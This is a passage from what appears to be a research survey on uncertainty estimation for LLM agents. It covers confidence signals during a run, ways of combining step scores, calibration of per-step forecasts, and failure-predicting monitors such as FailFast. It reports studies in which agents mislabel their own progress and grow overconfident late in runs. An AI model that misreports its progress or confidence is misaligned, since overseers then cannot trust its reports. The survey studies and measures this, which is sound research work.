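| Research, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Research, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Research, GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Research, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Research, Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Command line, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Command line, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
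| Command line, GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Token scores were generally weaker, even at the end of a run. The perplexity of the last step had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.85, depending on the model and benchmark. Disagreement between the eight runs, which the researchers computed for two models, outperformed final stated confidence only on Humanity's Last Exam.

Combining information across steps or measures barely helped. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway mean from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on stated confidence and four token scores did no better at any point than stated confidence alone.

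A warning based on the halfway score would be of little use. Flagging runs with confidence below 80% at that point caught 62% of the failures. Of the flagged runs, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, the same threshold caught only 46% of the failures, but 95% of the flagged runs had failed. A live system also couldn't use the halfway score as a warning, because the halfway point is known only once the run has ended.

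### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to path switching, where an agent drops one line of search and tries another. Confidence in the abandoned line then has little bearing on the final answer.

In one run, the agent's confidence was lowest just before it found the answer. It had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence was 70% and then 65% as it searched using the ambassador clue, 60% when it switched to the Nobel clue, and 55% when it combined the two. At the next step, it opened the page of Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose to 85% and eventually 95%.

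The researchers used 24 text patterns to detect switches, matching phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They compared the results with human annotations of 200 runs. Almost every detected switch was real, but the detector missed about a quarter of the real switches. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. It found at least one in 70% of runs on BrowseComp-zh and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam.

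The rank correlation between confidence and a correct final answer stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last detected switch, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 by the fifth step after it. Hard questions might cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so the researchers repeated the analysis for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp separately at three levels of difficulty. AUROC rose after the last switch at every level, for example from 0.49 to 0.74 on the hardest questions.

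This does not prove that switching causes the weak early scores. The last switch can be identified only in hindsight. The steps after it are the end of the run, when the agent may already have an answer to check, so confidence might become more informative then even without switching. Early scores were also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected switch, although the longer runs used for the AUROC analysis may have switched more often than the rest.

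Agents on TerminalBench switched less, about twice per run, and their confidence halfway through was more informative. Li and colleagues suggest that running a command changes files and so commits the agent to its approach, while a web search does not. But AUROC on these tasks was nearly as high at 20% of the run as at 50%. If confidence tracked errors as they accumulated, AUROC should have risen more clearly. The agents may instead have recognized some tasks as hard from the start.

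### Acting during a run or after it

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using stated confidence. With AUQ, the agent pauses to reflect and replan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. With BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes its run and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again from scratch with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten runs.

Restarting after the run gave two models higher accuracy on all three research benchmarks for about the same number of steps. Accuracy kept rising with each additional retry.

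The two methods differ in more than timing, because a restart also clears the history and rules out one wrong answer. Either effect could help regardless of when the agent acts. A comparison with restarts triggered at random would show how much the confidence score contributes. Restarting is also unusually safe in web research, whereas a restarted shop agent would still have the mixed units in its files unless someone restored the files first.

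### Scoring completed tool-use runs

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested the same three families on BFCL's multi-turn tool-use tasks and on τ²-bench's simulated airline, telecom and retail customer service, using GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. They scored one completed run per task and made three repeats to measure consistency. The results therefore concern recognizing a failed run afterwards, which should be easier than predicting it.

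The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models for one score from each family. The last row uses no uncertainty at all and simply predicts that shorter runs succeed:

| Score | BFCL | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, averaged over steps | 0.52–0.70 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.47–0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.85 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.61–0.85 | 0.59–0.71 |
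| Action-set consistency | 0.68–0.77 | 0.22–0.82 | 0.38–0.85 | 0.64–0.74 |
| Fewer turns | not reported | 0.67–0.78 | 0.40–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 |

P(True), a self-assessment score, transferred best to BFCL and was above chance everywhere except on airline tasks. It needs only one extra model call, and Bouchard and Chauhan recommend self-assessment as the low-compute default. On airline tasks, a consistency score did best among the three families of scores for four of the five models. But there were only 50 of these tasks, and the advantage over self-assessment was statistically clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. Counting turns on airline tasks did better than self-assessment for four models and about as well for the fifth.

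Token probabilities did not reliably predict failure, because the result depended on how the researchers combined the steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average probability of an action over all steps had an AUROC of 0.73. The probability of the first action had an AUROC of only 0.23, which means the model was usually more confident in that action in runs that failed. Of 240 combinations of token score, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, 21 of them by more than chance would explain.

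Agreement between runs is misleading when a model keeps failing in the same way. A separate language model judged whether pairs of τ²-bench runs reached the same outcome. It found a match in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where only one did, and 40% where both failed. On telecom tasks, where GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, this measure had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

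Consistency can also be measured during a run, with less compute, by resampling only the next action. Bouchard and Chauhan did this five times at each of 647 decision points in GPT-4o-mini's airline runs. On average, the model chose the same tool, or again chose to write to the customer, 92% of the time, although it failed 76% of the tasks. The best AUROC for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones was 0.59, from a sample with only 12 successes.

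### Coding agents and closed models

Signals during a run were also weak in tests of closed models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult coding tasks. A second copy of each model read the run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and estimated the chance of success. The AUROC of these estimates was between 0.49 and 0.64. It rose during the run for Gemini, fell for Claude and stayed near 0.53 for GPT.

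Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell in both successful and failed runs. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful runs (by 46 points) than in failed ones (by 38).

Confidence in the finished work was no better, with an AUROC of 0.51–0.58, far below the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference. A research agent can check whether a person on a web page matches every clue, while the reviewers in the coding study could read the code but not run it. The final AUROC of 0.79–0.87 on TerminalBench, where agents could run commands, is consistent with this explanation.

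In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on 499 easier coding tasks and asked them after every tool call to estimate their chance of eventually succeeding. AUROC improved over the run for four of the five OpenAI models, but for all the Claude Sonnet models it rose early and then fell below its starting value. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, which narrowed the gap between the two.

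Token probabilities can help predict whether the next command will produce an error, which is a narrower question than whether the run is failing. Grotov and Malykh (2026) tested this with Qwen3-Coder-480B in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* On the SWE-bench Verified coding tasks, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, and the average log-probability of its latest block of text had an AUROC of 0.68. A classifier trained on many features of the token probabilities reached 0.82.

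They also had a small open model read the agent's text and assign its own probabilities to the tokens, which works even when the agent's provider doesn't release them. This method reached 0.77. Using the score to block risky commands and make the agent replan reduced errors from 21% to 15% of calls, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 49% to 44%. Preventing crashes also does little to correct mistaken beliefs that produce no error message.

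Weak signals can still save resources if a system stops only the least promising runs. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the ten lowest token probabilities at each step, the length of the output and how much it repeated the previous step. With a small Qwen3 model on web questions and coding tasks, early stopping cut the energy wasted on failed runs by 15–20% and lost fewer than 5% of the successful runs. The classifiers were trained on the same kinds of tasks, and two of their three types of feature, length and repetition, do not measure uncertainty.

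### What a mid-run score may be tracking

A score may predict failure because it reflects the difficulty of the task or how long the run has lasted, rather than accumulated errors. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that attempts at the same coding task tend to end the same way. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

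Token scores also depend on the kind of text. Grotov and Malykh found that entropy is high while a coding agent reasons and much lower when it writes a command, so a step can look more uncertain just because it contains more reasoning. Scores also vary with the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the same model's wrong answers had lower entropy than its correct ones in one harness and higher entropy in another. Repetition can also lower a token's uncertainty score, and *TRACER* (2026) notes that token confidence can stay high while an agent is stuck in a loop.

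Agents' reports of their progress can also be wrong. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents on τ²-bench label the stage of the task in each message to the customer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 12% of the time in between. Once the researchers allowed for a formatting problem, GPT-6 Astra was always right in the middle of a task but recognized only 48% of completed tasks. Newer models may be better at reporting their progress, though a correct label does not show that the work so far is sound.

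The wording of the question also matters. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, agents rated how likely the current step was to find relevant information. In a follow-up with one model, they rated whether continuing on the current path would lead to the right answer. In neither case did they rate whether the run would succeed if they could change direction. Wording can't fully explain the weak signals, though, because Kaddour and colleagues also found them when asking about success on the whole task.

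An agent can have low confidence in its current path and still have a good chance of success. Suppose an agent has five equally likely leads, only one of which is right, and has time to check them all. Its confidence in the first lead should be only 20%, but it will find the answer as long as it can recognize the right lead. Another agent might settle on a wrong lead with 90% confidence and never check the others. A rule that interrupts agents when their confidence is low would stop the first agent and let the second continue.

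## Combining step-by-step uncertainty into one estimate for the whole run

A weak score at one step might be useful when combined with the scores from other steps. The aim is a trajectory-level estimate, a single probability that the whole run will succeed. The simplest methods add the uncertainties or multiply the confidences, but both can mislead even when every step's score is accurate.

### Adding up uncertainties

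Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a run as the uncertainty of everything that happens in it. At turn $i$ the agent takes action $A_i$ and receives observation $O_i$, and $E_i$ stands for the interaction log and the database together. If uncertainty is measured by entropy, the total for $T$ turns is a sum:

$$U(\text{run}) = U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\,\big]$$

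The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. The terms in brackets are the uncertainty at each step about the agent's action and about the reply from the user or tool. Many earlier scores simplify this sum by leaving out the reply terms and taking the total, maximum or weighted average of the action terms.

This total measures how unpredictable a run is, not how likely it is to fail. An agent that must read three files, and is equally likely to read them in any order, has 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the order even if every order works. The total also never falls as a run continues, even when the agent asks the user a well-chosen question that should make success more likely. Oh and colleagues criticize existing methods because they track how uncertainty spreads but ignore how agents reduce it by gathering information.

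On τ²-bench's retail and telecom tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, average token uncertainty predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.47–0.66, and average stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.52–0.69. On telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than in successful ones.

### Multiplying confidences

Multiplying step confidences extends the $p^t$ model to steps with different chances of success, but still assumes that steps are independent. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show what happens when they aren't. Suppose a run has two steps and succeeds only if both do. Both steps succeed if the coin lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. An agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, but the product of its confidences is 25%, while the run succeeds 50% of the time.

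Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step still succeeds half the time, so confidences of 1/2 are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those confidences can be right in both.

For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

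$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, this equals $0.81 + 0.09\rho$. The run succeeds 81% of the time if the steps are independent, 85.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 90% if the steps always succeed or fail together. The lowest possible value is 80%, when the two steps never fail in the same run. The range widens with more steps. Twenty steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a 12% chance of an error-free run if they are independent, but dependence between the steps could put it anywhere from 0% to 90%.

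There is an exact product, but it uses conditional probabilities. Let $q_t$ be the chance that step $t$ succeeds given that every earlier step did. The chance that all $T$ steps succeed is then

$$R = q_1\,q_2\cdots q_T$$

This is called the survival form because each factor applies only to the runs that have survived so far. It gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 in the first coin example and 1/2 × 0 = 0 in the second. With $p = 0.9$ and a correlation of 0.5, the second factor is 0.855/0.9 = 0.95.

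An agent can't easily report $q_t$, because it would have to separate its confidence in the current step from its doubts about earlier ones. Estimating $q_t$ from data is also hard, because few runs survive to the later steps. If 10% of surviving runs fail at each step, only about 36 of 300 runs are left after 20 steps. The formula also assumes that failed steps can't be repaired, but agents often retry them.

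### How far the product is off in practice

Step confidences are often too high, and this can distort the combined estimate more than ignoring correlation between steps does. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 150 chains of four unrelated school maths problems, each chain in a single conversation. The product of the model's stated confidences averaged 0.84. The product of its actual accuracies was 0.37, and it got all four problems right in 42% of chains. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.47, while ignoring correlation lowered it by 0.05.

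Errors in these chains had a correlation of 0.09, and this was the only one of the four conditions where the correlation was distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence, but errors have little chance to spread between unrelated problems.

Correlation mattered more in ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, where each action changes the next situation. A step counted as correct if it did not increase the remaining distance to the goal, as calculated by a planning program. Qwen3.5-9B got its first 20 steps all correct with probability 0.62, whereas multiplying its accuracies at each step gives 0.49.

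Part of that gap arises because some games are harder than others. Comparing repeated attempts at the same game removes this effect. In that comparison, the correlation between a correct step and an error-free history was only 0.035, but it rose to 0.395 when a step had to make progress to count as correct. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two correlations were 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.265. Errors seem to cluster within runs, but how strongly depends heavily on what counts as an error.

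### Giving some steps more weight

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), a 2025 method, gives more weight to steps in critical situations. It multiplies each step's uncertainty score $u_t$ by a weight $w_t$, computed from the current situation and the history, and adds up the products. Suppose the shop agent has an uncertainty of 0.5 at its failed edit and 0.1 at each of nine other steps. The plain average is 0.14, but if the edit gets half of the total weight, the score is 0.30.

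SAUP has to learn its weights using a hidden Markov model (a statistical model of a sequence of unobserved conditions) and labelled examples from the domain where it will be used, according to *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025). The weights also can't help if the agent was confident at the critical step, because a small uncertainty multiplied by a large weight is still small.

UProp itself needs no labels. It splits the uncertainty at each step into an intrinsic part, which remains once the earlier decisions are fixed, and an inherited part, which comes from variation in those decisions. For two decisions $y_1$ and $y_2$, the split is

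$$H(y_2)=H(y_2\mid y_1)+I(y_2;y_1)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose an agent chooses between two plans with equal probability, and each plan fully determines the next action. The next action then has zero intrinsic uncertainty, so an ordinary per-step score would treat it as certain. But it inherits one bit from the choice of plan.

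Computing mutual information exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp approximates it:

1. At each step, the agent samples ten possible actions and carries out one of them.
2. The probabilities of the ten samples give the intrinsic uncertainty.
3. The inherited uncertainty depends on how much the samples at earlier steps differed from the actions taken, according to a simple comparison of their text.
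4. The agent repeats the whole process for ten runs, and UProp averages the length-adjusted scores of the runs that reach the answer in question.

A 20-step task therefore requires about 2,000 sampled actions, compared with 20 in an ordinary run. The agent carries out 200 of the 2,000. Repeating a run also requires restoring the environment if the agent has changed it.

The length adjustment changes what the score means. If $u_t$ is the intrinsic and $v_t$ the inherited uncertainty at step $t$, the score for one run is

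$$\frac{\sum_t (u_t+v_t)}{\sum_t (1+v_t/u_t)}=\frac{\sum_t w_tu_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=1+\frac{v_t}{u_t}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of intrinsic uncertainty, so UProp resembles SAUP with calculated weights instead of learned ones. If every step has the same intrinsic uncertainty, the inherited part cancels out.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3. On operating-system tasks from AgentBench, its mean AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven simpler scores calculated from the same samples. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered AUROC on the AgentBench tasks by 0.04–0.07. These gains are modest for a method that needs ten runs per task. UProp also depends on disagreement between samples, and there is none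 if the shop agent assumes in every sample that its edit worked.

### Linking related steps

The methods above represent a run as a sequence of steps. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead represents it as a graph, which can link an early mistake directly to the later steps that depend on it. Its method, RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), uses the agent's messages, tool calls and token probabilities, along with the environment's replies. RUPA gives each agent step an initial uncertainty based on entropy, and each reply one based on warning signs such as errors, conflicting feedback and empty output.

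Fixed rules then link each step to related earlier events. The link's strength is 0.95 for a repeated action, 0.85 for feedback that signals trouble, and 0.35 for the immediately preceding event. Strength falls by a fifth with each additional step of distance. RUPA also adjusts the weights for how informative each type of link is, and adds a penalty when the current step seems unrelated to the original goal.

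Suppose the previous event had an uncertainty of 0.2, and an error message three steps back had 0.8. Leaving out those last two adjustments, the weights are 0.35 and 0.85 × 0.8² = 0.54, so the inherited uncertainty is

$$\frac{0.35\times0.2+0.54\times0.8}{0.35+0.54}\approx0.56$$

So the old error dominates, even though the latest event looked fine. RUPA mixes this value with a fading average of earlier uncertainty, adds the current step's uncertainty, and passes the result to later steps. It compares texts with an embedding model or, if none is available, by the words they share. It doesn't require repeated runs.

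RUPA treats empty output as a warning sign, so it might react to the shop agent's silent edit. But it would also react to successful edits, which produce no output either.

Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with other methods on τ²-bench, TerminalBench 2.0 and GAIA. They included TRACER, which combines warning signs from the interaction across a run. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three benchmarks:

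| Model | Entropy | Sequence probability | SAUP | TRACER | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
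| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, beating the better of the two simple scores by 0.03–0.09. It led in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but on τ²-bench with gpt-oss-120B it scored 0.577 against UProp's 0.716. The choice of agent model affected results much more than the choice of method.

The links seem to matter. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random ones lowered AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing the graph did. Among the GAIA runs with the lowest entropy, RUPA distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of about 0.85, while token probabilities did no better than chance. RUPA may therefore help detect confident mistakes. However, much of the added information comes from repeated actions and error messages, so RUPA partly detects bad behaviour rather than measuring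 the agent's uncertainty.

RUPA can also select the least uncertain of several candidate actions at each step. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised success on TerminalBench from 10.5% with random choices to 21.3%, compared with 15.0% for SAUP. TerminalBench has 89 tasks, so the lead over SAUP is about six tasks.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration takes this approach further by extracting features from the entire run, from broad trends to small-scale stability. A simple model trained on past outcomes converts these features into a probability of success. The method needs labelled runs for training, but it can score a run without repeating it. Its developers tested it on eight benchmarks with several models and agent frameworks. Lin and colleagues credit it with good calibration and ranking, but they did not test it themselves because they would have had to rebuild it and would have been measuring their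 own version.

### Checking forecasts at every step

A warning system needs an estimate before the run ends. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to estimate the probability that they would eventually succeed. They scored these forecasts with what they call trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which is the ordinary expected calibration error calculated on the forecasts from all steps of all runs together.

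They compared the agents' forecasts with the running product of step confidences and with a baseline that knew only the step number. The baseline was a simple statistical model fitted to the outcomes of other runs. One test used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles within six steps. The others used 134 ALFWorld games with a limit of 50 steps, for a total of 512 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and 416 by Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives TC-ECE, where lower is better, followed by AUROC:

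| Estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was a better predictor of a run's outcome than the agents' own forecasts on both measures, by margins too large to be due to chance. Successful runs finish and drop out, so the runs left at later steps are more likely to fail. With Qwen3.5-9B, runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while those on the hardest type averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run still going at step 40 will therefore probably fail.

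However, all runs at the same step have the same step number, so its AUROC at any fixed step is exactly 0.5. It scores well only because the measure pools early and late steps. Pooling may also explain part of Llama's result of 0.293. Llama's forecasts rose as runs got longer and success became less likely, which lowers the pooled AUROC even if the forecasts rank runs correctly at each step.

### Overconfidence late in a run

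The pooled calibration error has its own blind spot. If agents forecast 60% early on when 80% of runs will succeed, and 60% later when 40% will, an equal number of early and late forecasts gives an error of zero. Lin and colleagues found this kind of shift on HotpotQA:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% |
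| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

The agent was too pessimistic at the start and too optimistic from step 3 on. It lowered its forecasts after step 3, but not nearly enough to reflect how badly the longer runs turned out. Adjusting all forecasts with one correction curve reduced the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap at step 6 grew from 32 to 41 points.

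The same pattern appeared over longer runs. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points too pessimistic over the first ten steps and 42 points too optimistic over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B was too optimistic throughout, by 30 points early and 83 points late. At the same time, both models were underconfident in individual steps, so correcting one kind of confidence does not correct the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 66%, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large, at 0.248. Gemini was overconfident by 25 points early in the run and 61 points late. Its forecasts still ranked runs better than the step number, which was uninformative because the runs were so short and similar.

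Late overconfidence appeared in all four tests, so the direction of the shift is fairly secure. The size of the shift in Gemini is uncertain, because the late figure is based on 13 forecasts and the 95% interval runs from 33 to 84 points. On HotpotQA, the differences between Qwen's forecasts and the step number could be due to chance, and two thirds of those runs had exactly three steps. The long runs all come from one simulated benchmark and two small models, so they don't show how a frontier model's forecasts would change over 50 steps.

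### How run length can give away the outcome

A run's final length often indicates whether it succeeded, but the length is unknown until the run ends. On HotpotQA, 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that used all six. When Lin and colleagues added the final length to the step-number baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645, higher than that of any estimate available during the run. With Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, adding the final length raised AUROC by about 0.22.

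A whole-run score can unintentionally reflect the run's length. If an agent has 0.1 bits of uncertainty at every step, the sum is 1 bit for a 10-step run and 5 bits for a 50-step run. If long runs tend to fail, the sum will predict failure even though the uncertainty at each step was identical. Averaging removes that effect, but other features still depend on length. For example, a long run has more chances to contain a repeated action or an error message. A score measured at the halfway point of each run also depends on the final length, because that length determines where the halfway point is.

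Neither Duan and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues compared their methods with run length as a baseline. Yet turn counts alone predicted outcomes well on Bouchard and Chauhan's airline tasks, so some of the advantage of UProp and RUPA could come from length. A fairer test would compare only runs that have reached the same step, using only data from up to that step.

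## Models trained to predict progress and final outcome

An agent's own confidence is a weak guide to whether its run will succeed. Another approach is to train a separate model to predict success, using past runs with known outcomes. If silent edits often preceded failure in those runs, this model can learn to lower its estimate of success after a silent edit, even when the agent's confidence stays high.

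### What the model should predict

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) define the target as

$$q_t = P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $Y$ is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the value of the situation, and a model that predicts it a value estimator.

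Suppose a silent edit like the one the shop agent made works 60% of the time. The task succeeds 90% of the time when the edit worked and 10% when it didn't. After the empty reply, $q_t$ is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, however confident the agent is. The target also depends on what the agent tends to do next, so an agent that usually reopens files after silent edits would have a higher $q_t$ at the same point.

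### Where the training labels come from

Nobody can observe $q_t$ directly, because a single run only succeeds or fails. The easiest way to get training labels is to label every partial history with the final outcome of its run. A failed 40-step run then provides 40 examples labeled as failures, including histories that end before the decisive mistake.

These labels are noisy but unbiased estimates of $q_t$. If 1,000 runs start with the same correct step and 600 of them fail, the model can learn from the labels that success is 40% likely after that step. They would be wrong only as labels for whether a mistake has already happened. But long histories rarely repeat exactly, so a model with limited data may learn to associate harmless early steps with failure. All 40 labels also come from one outcome, so they contain much less information than 40 separate runs.

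Repeated continuations give a more direct estimate. Researchers restore the environment to its state at step $t$, let the agent finish several times, and record how often it succeeds. This avoids judging an early step by a single run that may have failed because of a later mistake. But with eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Running eight continuations from every step of a 20-step run takes about 1,500 extra steps, and the method only works if the environment can be restored.

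A process reward model scores individual steps instead of the whole run. People or other models label whether each step helped, and the reward model learns from those labels. The labels depend on how labelers treat harmless exploration and steps that follow sensibly from an earlier mistake. The step scores must also be combined to give a probability of success.

### How well models judge single steps

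Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The steps came from 1,000 runs on question-answering and tool-use tasks. Steps that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps.

Even under this strict rule, 64% of the steps in failed BFCL runs and 47% in failed τ²-bench runs were correct. A model that treats every step of a failed run as a mistake would therefore be wrong about many of them.

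The researchers then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched 81.6% of the human labels but identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs. That figure includes error-free runs in which the model found no errors. The researchers looked more closely at the mistakes of Gemini without thinking and a smaller Qwen model. Both labelled too many steps as correct and had the most trouble with neutral ones. All the models could read the complete run, so a live monitor, which has only the steps so far, would probably do worse.

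Step scores can still add information to a prediction of the outcome. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking chose among eight attempts at each GAIA question, it chose correctly 56.6% of the time using predicted outcomes alone and 64.2% of the time when it also considered step scores. The percentages correspond to 53 questions, so the gain is only four.

### FailFast, a monitor for coding agents

FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that monitors a coding agent and predicts whether its run will fail. It comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* by Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), which also describes a method for restarting the runs that FailFast stops. FailFast reads the software issue, the agent's last eight steps, and the latest step that changed the code. It doesn't use the agent's token probabilities or internal activations, so it also works with closed models.

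For training and testing, the researchers had Qwen3.6-27B attempt each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues 11 times. They trained the monitor on 350 issues and tested it on 100 others. It learns from three targets:

- **Final outcome:** whether the finished run solved the issue.
- **Test progress:** the share of the tests for the issue that the current code has fixed. To measure this, the researchers replayed the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the software and ran the tests.
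- **Ranking:** which of two partial runs on the same issue eventually succeeded.

The training loss combines them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(s,y) + 0.5\,\mathrm{BCE}(\hat g,g) + 0.25\,[-\ln\sigma(s_+-s_-)]$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss for a yes-or-no outcome), $s$ is the monitor's score for success, and $y$ is the outcome. $g$ is the true test progress, $\hat g$ is the predicted test progress, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In each pair of runs, $s_+$ is the successful run's score and $s_-$ is the failed run's score. The ranking term is 0.31 if the successful run scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

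The pairs discourage the monitor from relying on task difficulty or run length. Without them, it could predict many outcomes just by learning which issues are hard, or that failed runs tend to be long. The two runs in a pair are on the same issue and about equally far along, so neither difficulty nor length helps to rank them. However, the outcome term still rewards the monitor for recognizing hard issues, and issues that the agent always or never solves provide no pairs.

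The researchers convert the raw score into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to known outcomes. They combine this probability with the predicted test progress and how far along the run is. An alarm requires several high readings and cannot occur in the first 20 steps, when the scores are noisy. The researchers choose the settings that catch the most failures while stopping about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. They made this choice using predictions on the evaluation data, but a check that kept the issues separate gave nearly the same results.

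The table shows results at this 5% false-positive rate. It includes the AgentStop method of Pham and colleagues, adapted to check every step, and a rule that uses only the number of steps:

| Agent | Failed runs FailFast caught | Tokens saved, FailFast | Tokens saved, AgentStop | Tokens saved, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
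| Gemma 4 31B | 27.2% | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 16.0% | not applicable | 12.0% |

The same monitor saved tokens with all four agents, although it was trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B. Some of its advantage over the step-count rule comes from acting earlier. With Qwen3.5-9B, the two caught the same number of failures, but the monitor saved more tokens.

FailFast still missed about two thirds or more of the failures. With Qwen3.6-27B, 24% of the runs it stopped would have succeeded. Allowing it to stop a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded (a 25% false-positive rate) let it catch 68.3% of that agent's failures and save 49.0% of tokens.

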